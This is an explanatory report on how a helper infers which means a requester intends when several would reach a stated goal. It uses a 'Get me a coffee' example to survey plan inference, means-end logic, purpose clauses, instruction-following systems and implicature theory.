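# Working out which means a requester intends when several would reach the goal

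## Why a stated goal leaves the means open

Requests usually name a result and leave the method to whoever carries them out. A customer asks a builder for a warm house, or a manager asks for last month's figures. The requester will accept some methods and object to others. Choosing a way to reach an end is part of what philosophers since Aristotle have called practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do rather than about what is true. Interpreting a request is more complicated because the person acting is trying to meet someone else's end in a way the requester would accept.

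The rest of this report uses the example of someone in an office who says, "Get me a coffee." The person addressed, called the helper from here on, could use the office machine, walk to the café across the street, or take the full cup that a colleague has just put down. All three would get the requester a coffee. Hardly anyone would think the requester meant the colleague's cup, but the wording of the request doesn't rule it out. The table below defines the terms.

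| Term | Meaning | In the coffee example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | An utterance by which one party tries to get another to bring something about | "Get me a coffee" |
| Goal | The state of affairs that the requester wants to come about | The requester has a coffee |
| Means | An action or sequence of actions that would bring the goal about | Machine, café, colleague's cup |
| Intended means | The means, or range of means, that the requester has in mind or would accept as what the request was for | Perhaps the machine, perhaps either the machine or the café |
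| Underspecified request | A request whose words fit several means that the requester would not accept equally | The words fit the colleague's cup as well as the machine |
| Constraint | A limit on acceptable means that is not part of the goal | Leave other people's drinks alone |
| Domain | A setting with its own usual ways of doing things | This office |
| Default reading | The interpretation that a hearer gives a request when nothing in the context counts against it | "Make me one at the machine" |
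| Default rule | A rule of the form "in this domain, take this request to mean this means, unless there is a reason not to" | "Here, a coffee means one from the machine, unless there is a reason not to" |
| Exception | A condition under which a default rule does not apply | The machine is out of order |

### What the requester wants, what would work, what the requester means

Suppose the requester wants a coffee and has the coffee machine in mind, not knowing that it broke down an hour ago. The café or the colleague's cup would work, but the machine would not. What the requester wants, what would bring it about, and which means the requester intends are therefore three separate questions, and it is possible to answer one correctly and another wrongly.

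The computer scientist Martha Pollack separated the second question from the third in her work on programs that answer users' questions. To give useful answers, such programs try to infer the plan behind a question. Earlier ones used a single stock of facts about how actions work, and treated it as both the program's knowledge and the user's. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), Pollack argued that this fails whenever the user is mistaken. She took from the philosopher Michael Bratman a distinction between a plan as an abstract recipe, a structure of actions that achieves a result in the right circumstances, and a plan as a state of mind. Someone who infers another person's plan is trying to work out the state of mind, the actions that the person "has in mind", and the person may be wrong about what those actions would do.

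Pollack gives six conditions for having a plan to achieve a goal through a set of acts. The agent must believe that she can perform each act, that performing them all will achieve the goal, and that each act plays a role in achieving it. She must also intend each act, intend the whole set as a way of achieving the goal, and intend each act to play its role. The beliefs need not be true. In Pollack's example, an agent plans to find out how Kathy is feeling by looking up the hospital's number, calling, asking for Kathy's room and asking her. If Kathy has already gone home, the plan will fail, but it is still a plan. A request differs only in that another person performs some of the acts, so the requester believes that the helper can perform them and intends that the helper do so.

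Pollack's main example shows how the distinction is useful in practice. A user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. If the system has no such setting, the plan contains an act that nobody can perform, and a good answer offers another way to keep Tom out, such as a password-protected directory. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager, the act is possible but won't achieve its purpose. Pollack calls such a plan ill-formed, and a good answer explains that file permissions don't restrict system managers. If both parties know that Tom is on the faculty, the person answering can't see why the user expects the setting to help, which Pollack calls incoherence.

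To tell a mistaken plan from an incoherent one, the answerer must find a belief that would explain the user's expectation. Pollack writes such beliefs as conditional links, in which acts of one type amount to acts of another type if some condition holds. Under the simplest rule, the answerer assumes the user believes a link that the answerer also accepts. Under a second rule, the answerer assumes the user believes the same link without one of its conditions, which is how a sensible person could come to think that permissions bind everybody. Pollack built these rules into a demonstration system, SPIRIT, which handled a few key examples about computer mail. This shows that the analysis can run on a machine, but there was no test of how often it recovers real users' plans.

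The second rule gives the natural explanation of the broken machine in the office example. The helper knows that pressing the button produces coffee if the machine works, while the requester believes the same thing without that condition. A helper who discovers the fault learns that the intended means will fail. This doesn't show that the requester meant the café all along.

### What follows from wanting the end

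A goal narrows down what to do, because facts about what leads to what don't support any action without one. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of somebody who reasons that there are good Jersey cows in the Hereford market and so goes there. The same fact would be a reason to stay away for a person who wanted to run the farm into the ground, and no reason to do anything for a person with no interest in Jerseys. But even when the goal is given, the facts usually support several actions.

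Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, recounts an example that Anthony Kenny took from Aristotle in a 1966 article, "Practical Inference". A doctor reasons: this man is to be healed; if his humours are balanced he will be healed; if he is heated his humours will be balanced; if he is rubbed he will be heated; so I'll rub him. This is deductively invalid. Its form is "P; if Q then P; if R then Q; if S then R; therefore S", and the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false, since the doctor could heat the man with blankets instead. The coffee example is invalid in the same way. The requester is to have a coffee, and will have one if the helper goes to the café, but it doesn't follow that the helper is to go to the café.

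Georg Henrik von Wright, in work that began in 1963, repaired the inference by strengthening the premises from "if" to "unless". In his example, somebody wants a hut to be fit to live in, and it never will be unless it is heated, so the person has to heat it. Because the act is a necessary means to the end, the conclusion is hard to resist. Von Wright thought that a person who does not act either did not really want the end or did not think the act necessary. Thomason objects that such premises are seldom true. There is more than one way to heat a patient, and choosing among the ways is a characteristic part of reasoning from ends to means, so an account that assumes a single way leaves out the hard part. Similarly, "Unless the helper uses the machine, the requester will have no coffee" is false if the helper can also buy coffee at a café.

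Beddor and Goldstein's *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* defends the principle that a person is irrational if she intends an end but doesn't intend an act within her control that she is certain is necessary for it. For example, someone who intends to cook a feast and knows that it requires a trip to the grocery store would be irrational not to intend the trip. No such principle covers consequences that a person merely foresees. A drinker who expects a hangover doesn't thereby intend to have one. In the office example, the requester intends to have a coffee, and taking the colleague's cup would provide one and leave the colleague without. It doesn't follow that the requester intends the taking or the colleague's loss, because the requester can get a coffee without either.

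### A formal version

Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2006), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, give these notions exact definitions. They use propositional dynamic logic, a logic that computer scientists developed for reasoning about what programs do. A model consists of states of the world, and each action leads from a state to a set of possible outcomes. Write [α]φ for "every possible outcome of action α makes φ true" and ⟨α⟩φ for "at least one possible outcome of α makes φ true". Then, for an agent in a given state:

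- α is a *weakly sufficient* means to φ if ⟨α⟩φ holds: doing α might bring φ about.
- α is a *strongly sufficient* means to φ if [α]φ holds and α is possible: doing α will bring φ about. (The second clause is there because an impossible action has no outcomes, and so [α]φ would be true of it for any φ whatever.)
- α is a *necessary* means to φ if φ is attainable and every weakly sufficient means involves α, in the sense that one can't carry it out without doing α along the way. For this test, each alternative counts separately, so that the package "do m or n" can't serve as a counterexample to the necessity of m.

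The worked case is a footrace that starts when the starter's pistol goes off. The starter can load the pistol and pull the trigger. If the pistol is unloaded, loading it and then pulling the trigger is weakly sufficient for starting the race. Nothing is strongly sufficient, because the pistol sometimes misfires. Both actions are necessary, in that order, though other things may happen in between.

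In the coffee example, the machine may be out of beans and the café may have closed early, so both are only weakly sufficient means. The colleague's full cup, standing within reach, comes closest to being strongly sufficient. If the best means were the one most certain to reach the goal, the helper should take the cup. Hughes and colleagues allow for the opposite choice when they observe that an agent may give up certainty to avoid unwanted consequences, but something other than the goal has to make those consequences unwanted.

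They also observe that if an end has finitely many weakly sufficient means α₁, …, αₖ, then "α₁ or … or αₖ" is itself a necessary means. A person who wants the end is committed to doing one or another of them, but not to any particular one. For the coffee, that commitment is "machine or café or colleague's cup", together with whatever all three share, such as putting the cup in the requester's hands. Whenever the list has more than one entry, the goal does not logically determine which means to use, and even a cleverer helper could not work it out from the goal alone.

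The formalism leaves out two features of ordinary talk about means, which Hughes and colleagues defer to later work. An effective means need not be efficient, and people distinguish good means from bad ones. They also concede that human actions, unlike programs, have no clear set of basic steps, so the alternatives a person considers depend on context and expertise. For instance, a new employee who doesn't know about the café would consider fewer alternatives than the example lists.

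### Adding a wish

In response to the doctor's inference, Kenny kept the plain "if" premises and changed the standard that the conclusion has to meet. A deductive conclusion must be true if the premises are. Kenny asked instead whether a plan is *satisfactory*, meaning that carrying it out would satisfy every wish in a given set. Small places this among the views on which the premises of practical reasoning show an action to be choiceworthy, under rules of their own. Kenny's rules run in the opposite direction to deduction, so one may infer a plan from a wish when the plan, together with the facts, would guarantee the wish. These rules allow the doctor's inference, because rubbing leads by stages to healing.

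Many plans can satisfy the same wish. If the requester's only wish is for a coffee, then using the machine, going to the café and taking a colleague's cup all satisfy it. So does buying every coffee in the café, because a plan that does more than the wish requires still satisfies it. Further wishes rule out some of these plans. If the requester also wants colleagues to keep their drinks, taking the cup is ruled out. If they also dislike machine coffee, only the café remains. If the coffee must also arrive within five minutes and there is a long queue at the café across the street, no plan remains. Adding a wish can therefore make a satisfactory plan unsatisfactory, even though the plan still satisfies all the earlier wishes, whereas adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid.

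Thomason doubts that Kenny solved his own problem, since the proposal doesn't yield an account of validity that matches how people reason. Mitchell (1990), in *Validity and Practical Reasoning*, examines the more general idea behind it, that reasoning about what to do has validity conditions that reasoning about what is the case lacks. This dispute matters less for interpreting requests, because satisfactoriness can filter candidate means whether or not it counts as a kind of validity. Its weakness as a theory of good reasoning is that it lets through too much, but this accurately reflects how much a bare goal leaves open.

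*Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) argues that even an inference from a desired end to a necessary means is defeasible (further considerations can overturn it), because a plan should also fit the agent's other ends as far as possible. If the machine were broken and the café shut, taking the colleague's cup would be the only way to get a coffee, but most requesters would rather go without.

Side effects can defeat the goal itself, as well as conflict with the requester's other wishes. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a suitor who reasons that his sweetheart might accept him if he had money, that robbing her is a way to have money, and that he should therefore rob her and propose. Each premise is reasonable by itself. They argue that "if I had money, she might accept" holds for the normal ways of having money, but robbing her creates an abnormal situation in which he has money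 and she hates him. The way an intermediate result is reached affects what else is true once it is reached. A helper who thinks "a coffee is a coffee" makes the same mistake on a smaller scale, since a requester who would normally be glad of a coffee may be mortified to receive one that belongs to the person at the next desk.

### "Choose the most efficient means"

One reply is that a goal comes with an unspoken instruction to reach it as cheaply as possible, in which case the helper need only compare costs. The figures below are invented for illustration, with the helper's time priced at €0.50 a minute.

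| Means | Helper's time | Price | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office machine | 4 min = €2.00 | €0.50 | €2.50 |
| Café | 12 min = €6.00 | €3.50 | €9.50 |
| Colleague's cup | 1 min = €0.50 | €0.00 | **€0.50** |

The colleague's cup is easily the best option if only time and money count. But the colleague filled it at the machine, and the requester's dislike of machine coffee adds a cost of €8.00. The colleague's loss of a drink and some goodwill adds another €12.00.

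| Means | Total from above | Requester's dislike | Colleague's loss | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office machine | €2.50 | €8.00 | €0.00 | €10.50 |
| Café | €9.50 | €0.00 | €0.00 | **€9.50** |
| Colleague's cup | €0.50 | €8.00 | €12.00 | €20.50 |

The café is now cheapest. If the dislike is valued at less than €7.00, the machine is cheapest instead. The cup costs less than the machine only if the colleague's loss is under €2.00. Any of the three means can therefore be the efficient one for the same goal, depending on two numbers that don't appear in "Get me a coffee".

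A considerate helper often knows roughly what these numbers are, and then minimising cost is a good way to choose. But the helper has drawn the numbers from knowledge of the requester, the colleague and the office, and so has already interpreted the request before doing any arithmetic. There may also not always be a single scale for the arithmetic. In Thomason's example of factory scheduling, the aims include meeting order dates, shortening the time that work spends in process, making full use of machines and avoiding disruption on the shop floor. Sales staff will favour the first aim and production managers the second and third, and any single formula will leave some of them unhappy.

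In *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, Bench-Capon and Prakken present a logical system that accumulates the reasons for and against an action, including its good and bad side effects. The system compares alternative ways to reach the same goal by the values each promotes or sets back, and the ranking of those values varies by agent and context. If two ways both survive the comparison, the system does not settle the choice, and somebody has to choose between them on other grounds.

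Accurate prices would also not be enough, because the intended means depends on what the requester believes rather than on what would actually work best. A requester who thinks the café has closed may have meant the machine even if the café was in fact the better buy.

### "State the goal fully"

The other natural reply is that the requester should be more specific. If taking a colleague's coffee would satisfy "Get me a coffee", the requester should say "Get me a coffee that belongs to nobody else". If a cold coffee would still satisfy the request, they should add "hot". On this view, underspecification is carelessness that enough detail would fix.

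Extra words can rule out some means, as "from the machine" rules out the café and the cup. But there is reason to think that this process has no end. The best-known one is what John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). A full list of the conditions under which a rowboat will get somebody across a river must say that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and that they fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another.

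McCarthy's longer example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The solver is supposed to find a sequence of crossings. McCarthy imagines a solver who instead proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't mention but doesn't exclude. If the puzzle is changed to exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If helicopters are excluded too, he proposes a winged horse, or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat. When he is told the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. His answers show that a request can stay open because the requester never thought to rule out other means, such as the bridge, or never thought to mention conditions on which the expected means depends,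 such as the boat not leaking.

McCarthy considered it cheating to write into the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people understand the puzzle without being told this. He proposed circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to the conclusion that the only things of a certain kind are those whose existence follows from the known facts. Someone who knows only that A, B and C are blocks concludes that there are no other blocks, and withdraws that conclusion on learning that D is a block too. In the same way, one concludes that nothing prevents the use of the boat until one learns of a leak. McCarthy also argued against simply calling a bridge improbable. People settle on the ordinary picture, without bridges or monsters, before they think of such possibilities, so they have nothing yet to assign a probability to.

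The reply still fails with circumscription, which works only when combined with common knowledge about boats and rivers that the puzzle doesn't contain. The status of the conclusion also depends on the setting. By convention, nothing is relevant to a puzzle beyond what its text and common knowledge imply. But if six real people on a riverbank asked for advice, McCarthy notes, the same conclusion would be only a hypothesis, and it would be sensible to look for a bridge. The acceptable means could therefore differ even if the wording were identical.

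No requester can state a goal so fully that only one means remains, or needs to. "Use the machine" still leaves open which finger presses the button and which of twenty identical cups to use, but these choices don't matter to the requester. A request is underspecified, in the sense defined above, only when the remaining means differ in a way that does matter to the requester. Later sections cover the evidence about those differences, including what the requester says the coffee is for and what people in that office usually do.

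### Listing what a request leaves open

The steps below explain what has to be decided from the evidence. They draw on the definitions of Hughes and colleagues and on Katie Atkinson's list of sixteen critical questions for practical arguments, which Bench-Capon and Prakken set out. The questions include whether the action is possible, whether there are other ways to reach the same goal, whether the action has side effects that set back some value, and whether it rules out another worthwhile action.

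1. Write the goal as a state of affairs, using only what the request supplies. *The requester has a coffee.*
2. List the means that might bring it about, including ones that nobody would want. *Machine, café, colleague's cup.*
3. Strike out any that are impossible at present, and note what each of the others depends on. *The machine needs beans; the café must be open.* Keep a separate note of any means that the requester may wrongly believe to be available.
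4. Find what all the remaining means have in common. The goal settles that much. *Somebody hands the requester a cup of coffee.*
5. Compare the remaining means and write down how they differ: in cost and who bears it, in the result itself, in side effects on other people, and in what the helper will be unable to do meanwhile. *Twelve minutes against four; €3.50 from somebody's pocket; a better or worse drink; a colleague with or without one.*
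6. Cross out the differences that would not matter to the requester. *Which of the identical cups.* If none remain, any means on the list will do. Otherwise, turn each one that remains into a question.

"Get me a coffee" leaves open whether machine coffee is good enough, whether the helper can be away for twelve minutes, who pays at the café, and whether the requester would accept a drink taken from someone else.

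## Using the stated purpose to narrow the action

Some requests state both an action and its purpose, in the form "do A to do B", where "to do B" is called a purpose clause. The words for A usually fit many actions, but only some would bring about B, so the helper can discard the rest. A purpose clause is therefore evidence of which action the requester means, as well as an explanation of why they want it.

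The computer scientist Barbara Di Eugenio studied purpose clauses for a project that animated human figures from written instructions. Di Eugenio's *Understanding Natural Language Instructions* (1992) discusses the example "Cut the square in half to create two triangles." Any straight cut through the centre halves a square, but only a cut along a diagonal produces triangles. The reader therefore cuts from corner to corner, although the instruction doesn't mention corners. Either diagonal will satisfy the requester.

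Her other main example is "Place a plank between two ladders." Someone who laid the plank on the floor between the ladders would have done what the words ask. If the instruction continues "to create a simple scaffold", the floor is wrong, and the reader works out that the plank has to rest on both ladders where a person can stand on it. Both versions use the same words for where to place the plank, so the difference must come from the purpose.

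A purpose can narrow the action even when the requester leaves it unspoken. In her dissertation proposal, *Goals and Actions in Natural Language Instructions*, Di Eugenio (1992) points out that "Open the door" calls for a small gap if the cat wants to come in, a wider one for a guest, and a propped-open door for movers with bulky furniture. Purposes can also be nested. The instructions for a stuffed toy tell the reader to attach the arms by pushing a needle through the body at the dots on the pattern. The pattern also has dots for the legs and head, but the reader can pick the right ones because this step is for attaching the arms.

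Some stated purposes require more than the stated action. "Tug gently on each wire to make sure it's secure" mentions only tugging, but a reader who finds a loose wire should also fix it.

Di Eugenio and Bonnie Webber later named this use of purpose clauses in *Pragmatic Overloading in Natural-Language Instructions* (1996). Stone, in *Economy in embodied utterances*, compares it to running two errands on one trip. The writer of the triangle instruction has to convey what the cut is for and where to make it, and one phrase conveys both. This works only if the reader can draw the inference. A reader who didn't know what a scaffold was couldn't work out from the longer instruction where to put the plank.

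### Doing B by doing A, and making B possible

Before using a purpose clause, the helper needs to know how the requested action is supposed to lead to the stated goal. Di Eugenio describes this link using two relations from earlier work on action.

*Generation* is the relation that English expresses with "by", as in turning on the light by flipping the switch. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced it in 1970. A generates B if:

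- A and B happen at the same time;
- A is not just a part of doing B, as playing one note is part of playing a chord;
- there are conditions C such that if A occurs while C holds, B occurs too. For the light, C includes a working switch, wire and bulb.

*Enablement* holds if A creates conditions that are necessary for doing B afterwards, though they may not be sufficient. For example, buying the ingredients enables somebody to cook a dish.

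Whether A generates B or enables it affects when the helper can stop. If A generates B, the helper only needs to do A. When a helper makes a cut to create triangles, the cut itself creates them. If A enables B, the helper still has to do B, and sometimes A has to continue while B happens. In "Hold the cup under the spigot to fill it with coffee", the holding must last as long as the filling. The purpose also narrows the action when A enables B. "Go to the mirror" means one thing if the next step is to look at oneself and another if it is to carry the mirror away.

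*Action Relations in Rationale Clauses and Means Clauses* (Balkanski, 1992) gives a way to tell whether one action enables another or accomplishes it. If John says that he inserted a diskette to back up his file, Mary can sensibly tell him to go ahead and back it up. If he says that he typed the copy command to back up his file, the same reply makes no sense, because he backed up the file by typing the command. Some purpose clauses link actions through a longer chain containing both relations, such as building a table to sell it at the market and so earn money for the rent.

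Balkanski also shows that a purpose clause doesn't guarantee success. "Mary reset the printer by pressing the button" implies that the printer was reset, but "Mary pressed the button to reset the printer" doesn't. One can add that pressing the button failed because she had forgotten to plug the printer in. Likewise, "Use the machine to get me a coffee" doesn't show that the machine works.

### How often each relation occurs

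Di Eugenio collected 101 consecutive purpose clauses, 51 from a how-to book on wall coverings and 50 from two craft magazines. She classified about 95% as generation and about 5% as enablement. The same texts contained only 27 clauses with "by", so these writers expressed generation mainly through purpose clauses.

The 95% figure includes indirect generation, in which A is one step in a sequence that as a whole generates B, so A alone was enough in fewer than 95% of cases. One of Di Eugenio's examples begins "To cut parts F measure 1-3/4" from the top and mark", and several more measurements follow before any cutting. She acknowledges in the proposal that the line between generation and enablement is blurred here, since one could equally say that the first step enables the result. The only case there that seemed to her truly to express enablement was "Unscrew the protective plate to expose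 the box", where the reader still has to take the plate off.

The sample is also narrow. People who write craft instructions are addressing strangers and spell out each step, and spoken requests between colleagues might show a different mix. The figures do support a modest default for instructions of this kind, of treating A as a way of doing B, or as part of one, and then checking for missing steps.

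### The algorithm

Di Eugenio's program interprets instructions of the form "do A to do B" using two stores of knowledge. One is a hierarchy of action types, in which "cut a square in half along the diagonal" is a kind of "cut a square in half", which is a kind of "cut". The other is a library of simple plans, each recording that some action or sequence of actions generates or enables another action.

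1. It looks up A and B in the hierarchy and notes whether it already has exactly those descriptions. If a description is new, the program works out where it belongs among the known ones.
2. It retrieves the plans in the library that lead to B.
3. If both descriptions were already known, it looks for a plan that leads directly from A to B. If there is none, it looks for a connection between A and one of the steps in a longer plan for B.
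4. If a description was new, it compares A with the action in the retrieved plan and chooses between them as the table below shows. If no single action leads to B, it makes the same comparison with the steps of longer plans.
5. It works out any assumptions that the connection needs, and adds the result to a record of what the helper intends to do.

Suppose the library records that cutting a square in half along the diagonal generates the action of creating two triangles. The wordings in the table are Di Eugenio's, except for the one with scissors.

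| How A compares with the action in the plan | Wording of A | Action the program chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is more general | "Cut the square in half" | Cut it in half along the diagonal |
| A is more specific | "Cut the square in half along the diagonal with scissors" | Do A as worded |
| Neither is more specific, but they are compatible | "Cut the square carefully" | Cut it carefully, in half along the diagonal |
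| They conflict | "Cut the square along a perpendicular axis" | None: the program signals failure |

Because of the hierarchy, the program doesn't need an exact match between the instruction and its stored plans. People can describe the same action in many ways, and a system that recognised only one wording would fail on most of them. But the program doesn't work out from geometry that a diagonal cut makes triangles; somebody has to put that fact in the library first. The method can therefore narrow an action only if the library already has a suitable plan for the purpose. Di Eugenio was still implementing the algorithm when she published it and gave no figures for how often it finds the right action.

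### Assumptions that make the purpose fit

The instruction "Go into the other room to get the urn of coffee" needs a different inference. The action is clear enough, but it only helps the listener get the urn if the urn is in that room. *On the Interpretation of Natural Language Instructions*, by Di Eugenio and White, shows how a program can infer this missing fact.

The library's general plan for moving an object is to go to where it is, get control of it, and take it to its destination. The program substitutes the urn for the object, then tries to match "go into the other room" with the first step, "go to where the urn is". They match only if the urn is in the other room, so the program assumes that it is.

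This also helps to settle which urn the requester means. Even if an urn of coffee is in plain view, the hearer takes the instruction to be about one in the other room. If the instruction were "Go into the other room to wash out the urn", the requester would probably mean the urn in view. Washing something out includes going to where the cleaning materials are, so the trip makes sense even if there is no urn in the other room.

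The assumption may be false. Di Eugenio and White imagine a helper who finds a note in the other room saying that the urn is in the next one. A helper does better to treat the assumption as something the requester probably believes, and to be ready to drop it. In the office example, "Go to the café to get me a coffee" rests on the assumption that the café is open, and a helper who knows that it has closed has a reason to say so before leaving.

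### Where the method stops

The program can detect a conflict between the stated action and its purpose but can't resolve it. If somebody says "Cut the square along a perpendicular axis to create two triangles", the cut described produces two rectangles, and producing triangles requires a different cut. Di Eugenio left open what to do next, though her proposal suggests that a failure could prompt an exchange with the user.

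The proposal also suggests that the purpose matters more than the action, since a cooperative hearer has to commit to the purpose but might choose another way of achieving it. "Don't use chemicals to clean your parquet floor" supports this, because it rules out a means but keeps the purpose. But this doesn't mean the helper may swap one means for another whenever both would work. A requester who says "Go to the café to get me a coffee" has asked the helper to go to the café, and may have a reason for not saying "machine". The proposal's algorithm is more cautious than its suggestion that the purpose matters more, because it makes the stated action more specific and never replaces it with a conflicting one.

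The library may also contain several plans for the same purpose, a case Di Eugenio's published paper leaves to future work. Her proposal sketches a partial answer, which is to prefer a plan that includes an action matching A. For instance, if there are several ways to get an urn of coffee, "go into the other room" favours those in which the helper walks somewhere. If more than one plan still fits, she suggests pursuing them in parallel or devising a measure of the best match, but doesn't say what that measure would be.

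A stated purpose also doesn't help the reader choose between means that serve it equally well. "Get me a coffee to keep me awake on the drive home" rules out decaf, but coffee from the machine, the café or a colleague's cup would keep the requester awake.

### Using records of what people did

Records of what people did when they received similar instructions can help in choosing among the remaining interpretations. *Interpreting Natural Language Instructions Using Language, Vision, and Behavior* (Benotti, Lau and Villalba, 2014) describes a system that uses such records. The system doesn't analyse purpose clauses or need a library of plans that links actions to purposes.

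The data came from a treasure hunt in virtual houses, in which one player had a map and typed instructions while the other moved through the rooms and pressed buttons. The recordings contain 3,417 instructions in English and 2,763 in German. The system pairs each instruction with what the follower did next, and a planning program replaces any wandering with an efficient route to the same result. When a new instruction arrives, the system keeps only the recorded reactions that are possible from the follower's current position. It groups the earlier instructions by the reaction they led to, then picks the group that best fits the new instruction's wording and the follower's situation.

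The results depended heavily on where the system marked the end of a reaction. After leaving a room as instructed, one follower might turn left and another right, although the instruction covered neither turn. The system's best accuracy was 50% in English and 59% in German when it counted everything up to the next instruction as part of the reaction. Accuracy rose to 77% and 74% when it counted only what the follower did before leaving the area visible from the starting point.

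| | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among the actions possible from a position | 21% | 21% |
| Best system, no correction | 77% | 74% |
| Best system, after up to one correction | 92% | 90% |

Two human annotators who saw the English instructions without the preceding conversation averaged 81%. Most of the system's errors came from instructions that depend on what happened earlier, such as "go back" or "press the green button again".

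To handle corrections, Benotti and colleagues let the instructor press a "cancel" button and rephrase. The system then discards the rejected interpretation and combines its scores for the old and new wordings. They tested this without real users, simulating each rephrasing with another recorded instruction that had led to the same reaction. Much of the improvement may come from having a second try, since two independent tries at 77% would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Real corrections could work better, because people can avoid the word that caused the trouble, or worse, because they often leave out what they have just said.

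The accuracy figures measure agreement with what the follower did, which is not always what the instructor meant. The planning step also removes some differences in how followers reach a goal, so two followers who take different paths to the pink room count as having done the same thing. The system can learn which button an instructor probably wants pressed, but not whether the instructor cares about the route. It also works only in the virtual houses where the recordings were made, and can't choose a reaction that nobody has had there before.

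## Reading a plain request as the usual way of doing it

Many requests include neither a purpose nor a method. When someone in the office says only "Get me a coffee", most helpers would go to the machine without thinking, because that is how people there get coffee. Linguists have tried to explain why short, ordinary wording conveys the usual way of doing something, and why a roundabout wording of the same request might not.

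Their explanations go back to the philosopher H. P. Grice, who introduced the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys by saying something else. If Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she answers that she has to work, he will gather that she isn't going. Grice thought hearers reach such conclusions by assuming the speaker is cooperating, which involves being truthful, sufficiently informative, relevant, clear and brief. He regarded these as rules for cooperative behaviour in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives the example of someone helping to build a house who hands over a hammer rather than a tennis racket, and straight nails rather than bent ones. Grice defined implicature only for statements, but commands can convey unstated things in much the same way, so it is reasonable to try the same explanations on requests.

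### Short wording and long wording

In *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), the linguist Stephen Levinson proposed that hearers apply a few general principles automatically. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, sets out the two that concern usual and unusual cases:

- The *I-principle* (for informativeness): a simple description suggests the stereotypical case. People who hear "road" picture one with a hard surface.
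- The *M-principle* (for manner): an unusual description suggests an unusual case. "Jack talked and talked" suggests that he talked for longer than people normally do.

"Bill stopped the car" suggests that Bill pressed the footbrake. Levinson's example "Bill caused the car to stop" suggests that he used a less direct method. Both sentences could be true of the same event, but they suggest different things because the speaker of the second chose a longer wording when a shorter one was available. If the two principles conflict, Levinson gives the M-principle priority, so the roundabout wording overrides the stereotype.

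Levinson expects such principles because speech is slow. People can prepare and understand utterances three to four times faster than they can pronounce them, so speakers save time by leaving out whatever hearers will fill in. A requester who wants coffee from the machine doesn't have to mention the machine. Hearers drop such an inference when they learn something that counts against it.

Laurence Horn, another linguist, had described the same pattern in 1984 as a *division of pragmatic labour*. When two expressions mean much the same thing, the shorter or more established one tends to describe stereotypical situations, and the longer one less typical ones. Horn's example is the pair "She stopped the machine" and "She got the machine to stop". He hoped to derive the pattern from two more basic rules, to say as much as you can and to say no more than you must. But according to the Stanford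 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both rules concern what a speaker says, and the two sentences about the machine plausibly say the same thing. Levinson therefore added a separate rule about how a speaker says it.

The same contrast appears in requests. A passenger who tells the driver "Stop the car" wants the driver to brake. "Get the car to stop" would be odd to say to a driver whose brakes work, because it suggests that braking isn't an option or that the person addressed isn't driving. In an office, "Get me a coffee" suggests using the machine, while "See to it that I have a coffee" suggests that the requester expects the helper to need some other way. The helper can't tell from the longer wording which way is meant. It might be going to the café or asking a colleague who is going out. The helper still doesn't have permission to take somebody else's cup, since an unusual means can also be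 unacceptable.

### Speakers and listeners who reason about each other

The Rational Speech Act model turns Grice's idea into a calculation. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its basic version as three layers of reasoning. Here, m is a meaning the speaker may have in mind, u is a wording, P(m) is how likely m is before anyone speaks, C(u) is the effort of producing u, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

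1. A *literal listener* rules out the meanings that the wording doesn't fit: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u fits m, and 0 otherwise.
2. A *speaker* prefers wordings that lead the literal listener to the right meaning at little cost: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(m | u) − C(u)]). The larger α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best wording.
3. A *pragmatic listener* asks which meaning would have made the speaker choose that wording: L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S₁(u | m).

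Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table, and the speaker may use one word to pick one out. The word "blue" fits two objects, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. A speaker who wanted the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With α at 1 and no costs, that speaker would say "circle" two times out of three and "blue" once. A speaker who wanted the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

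This works because the words fit different objects, but in the coffee request the short and long wordings fit the same means. Suppose the requester intends the usual means 80% of the time and an unusual one 20% of the time, α is 3, and the short and long wordings have costs of 1 and 2.

| | "Get me a coffee" | "See to it that I have a coffee" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal listener's probability for the usual means | 0.80 | 0.80 |
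| How often a speaker who means the usual way picks this wording | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| How often a speaker who means an unusual way picks this wording | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability for the usual means | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The speaker avoids the long wording because it takes more effort, but avoids it equally whichever means they have in mind, so the listener can't infer the means from the wording. The model does predict that a helper who hears the short request will go to the machine, but only because the machine was likely to begin with. It predicts the same choice for the long request, where Horn and Levinson expect a different one.

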